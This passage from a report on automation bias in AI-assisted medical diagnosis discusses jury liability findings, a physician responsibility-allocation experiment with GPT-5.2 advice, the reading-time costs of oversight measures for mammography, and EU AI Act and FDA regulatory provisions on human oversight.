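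A radiologist who knew of these results would have reason to agree with the AI even if she thought it was wrong. She can't be sure which of its flags are correct, and if she overrules a correct one, a jury may well find against her. Agreeing with a false alarm usually leads to another test, which is less likely to end in court.

The experiment didn't test how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a wrong all-clear from the AI, because in both versions of the story the AI was right and the radiologist disagreed with it. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading also reduces liability when the AI misses an abnormality. If jurors were just as harsh on radiologists who accepted an AI's mistake, the incentive to agree with the AI would be weaker.

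A hospital might instead try to make clinicians more careful by telling them they are responsible for the diagnosis. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, compared this with other ways of assigning responsibility. They analysed results from 96 physicians in China, 24 in each group. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 after each initial diagnosis, and could revise their answer if the AI disagreed.

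| What physicians learned about responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| A reminder of responsibility appears when the physician and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference, although the groups were too small to rule out an effect of several points in either direction. This is some evidence against the idea that physicians follow bad advice because they don't feel accountable. Physicians who shared responsibility did worse than the control group, but that difference could be due to chance. The reminder significantly improved accuracy, by 12.5 points.

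Liu and Wu suggest that such reminders could reduce automation bias. But physicians who got the reminder agreed with the AI and changed their answers more often than the control group, so the reminder may have reduced underreliance instead, by leading them to accept more of the AI's correct advice. Physicians with equal responsibility also agreed with the AI more, yet they were 22 points less accurate than those who got the reminder. Liu and Wu don't report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, so it's unclear what the two groups did differently.

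### What is left of the saved time

Some of these measures cancel the time savings expected from the AI. For example, a radiologist who reads 100 mammograms at 40 seconds each would need 67 minutes. If an AI tags 60 of them as normal and she spends only 20 seconds on each of those, she finishes 20 minutes sooner. But if she has to record her own reading of every mammogram before seeing the tag, she needs the full 67 minutes again, plus time to compare her readings with the AI's.

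Warnings about particular outputs take less time. If 10 of the 60 tags came with a warning, and she spent an extra minute on each of those mammograms, she would still save 10 minutes. But this works only if the warnings pick out the AI's errors. A reminder that appears when she disagrees with the AI adds much more time than its rarity suggests, because the software can't detect a disagreement until she has recorded her own reading. She would have to do that for every mammogram, including the majority on which they will agree.

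AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the researchers' view that double reading, which impressed the mock jurors, may also lengthen interpretation but should in theory reduce anchoring and automation bias. Deleting the AI's results would take no extra time, but the hospital would lose the records it needs to find out how often radiologists accepted the AI's mistakes.

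How much time a hospital gives up also depends on how it was saving time. A programme that drops most second readings, as in the MASAI trial, could require the remaining radiologist to read each mammogram before seeing the AI's score and still keep most of the saving, but it would lose any benefit from showing the score first.

### What regulators require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to overrely on its output (automation bias), and to disregard or override that output.

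These duties don't apply to diagnostic devices yet. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, EU legislators have postponed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They rejected a proposal to apply such requirements only through the medical device regulations. The European Commission made a similar proposal in its plans to revise those regulations. Osborne Clarke explains that, if it is adopted, the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, would no longer apply directly to these devices.

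The experiments suggest that making clinicians aware of overreliance is not enough to prevent it. A mild warning about computer-aided detection had no effect on overreliance, and 20 hours of AI training did not fully protect the physicians in the first Lahore trial. A provider could also tell clinicians which outputs are doubtful or hide the output until they have given their own answer.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates some software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so mammography systems remain devices. The fourth criterion is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

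The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software for time-critical decisions as failing the third criterion, which automatically made it a device. The new version mostly drops this rule and moves time pressure to the fourth criterion. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* attributes this to the FDA's view that automation bias is more likely when clinicians don't have enough time to consider other information. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how automated the software is, and that at least one passage of the new guidance still has the old rule, perhaps by oversight.

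The FDA's reasoning is consistent with the evidence that people rely on AI more when they are short of time. But a hospital can create time pressure that the software's maker didn't intend, for example by shortening appointments because it expects the software to save time. The exemption assumes that clinicians can review the software's reasoning, but *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance for industry and its own staff, doesn't require hospitals to give them time to do so.
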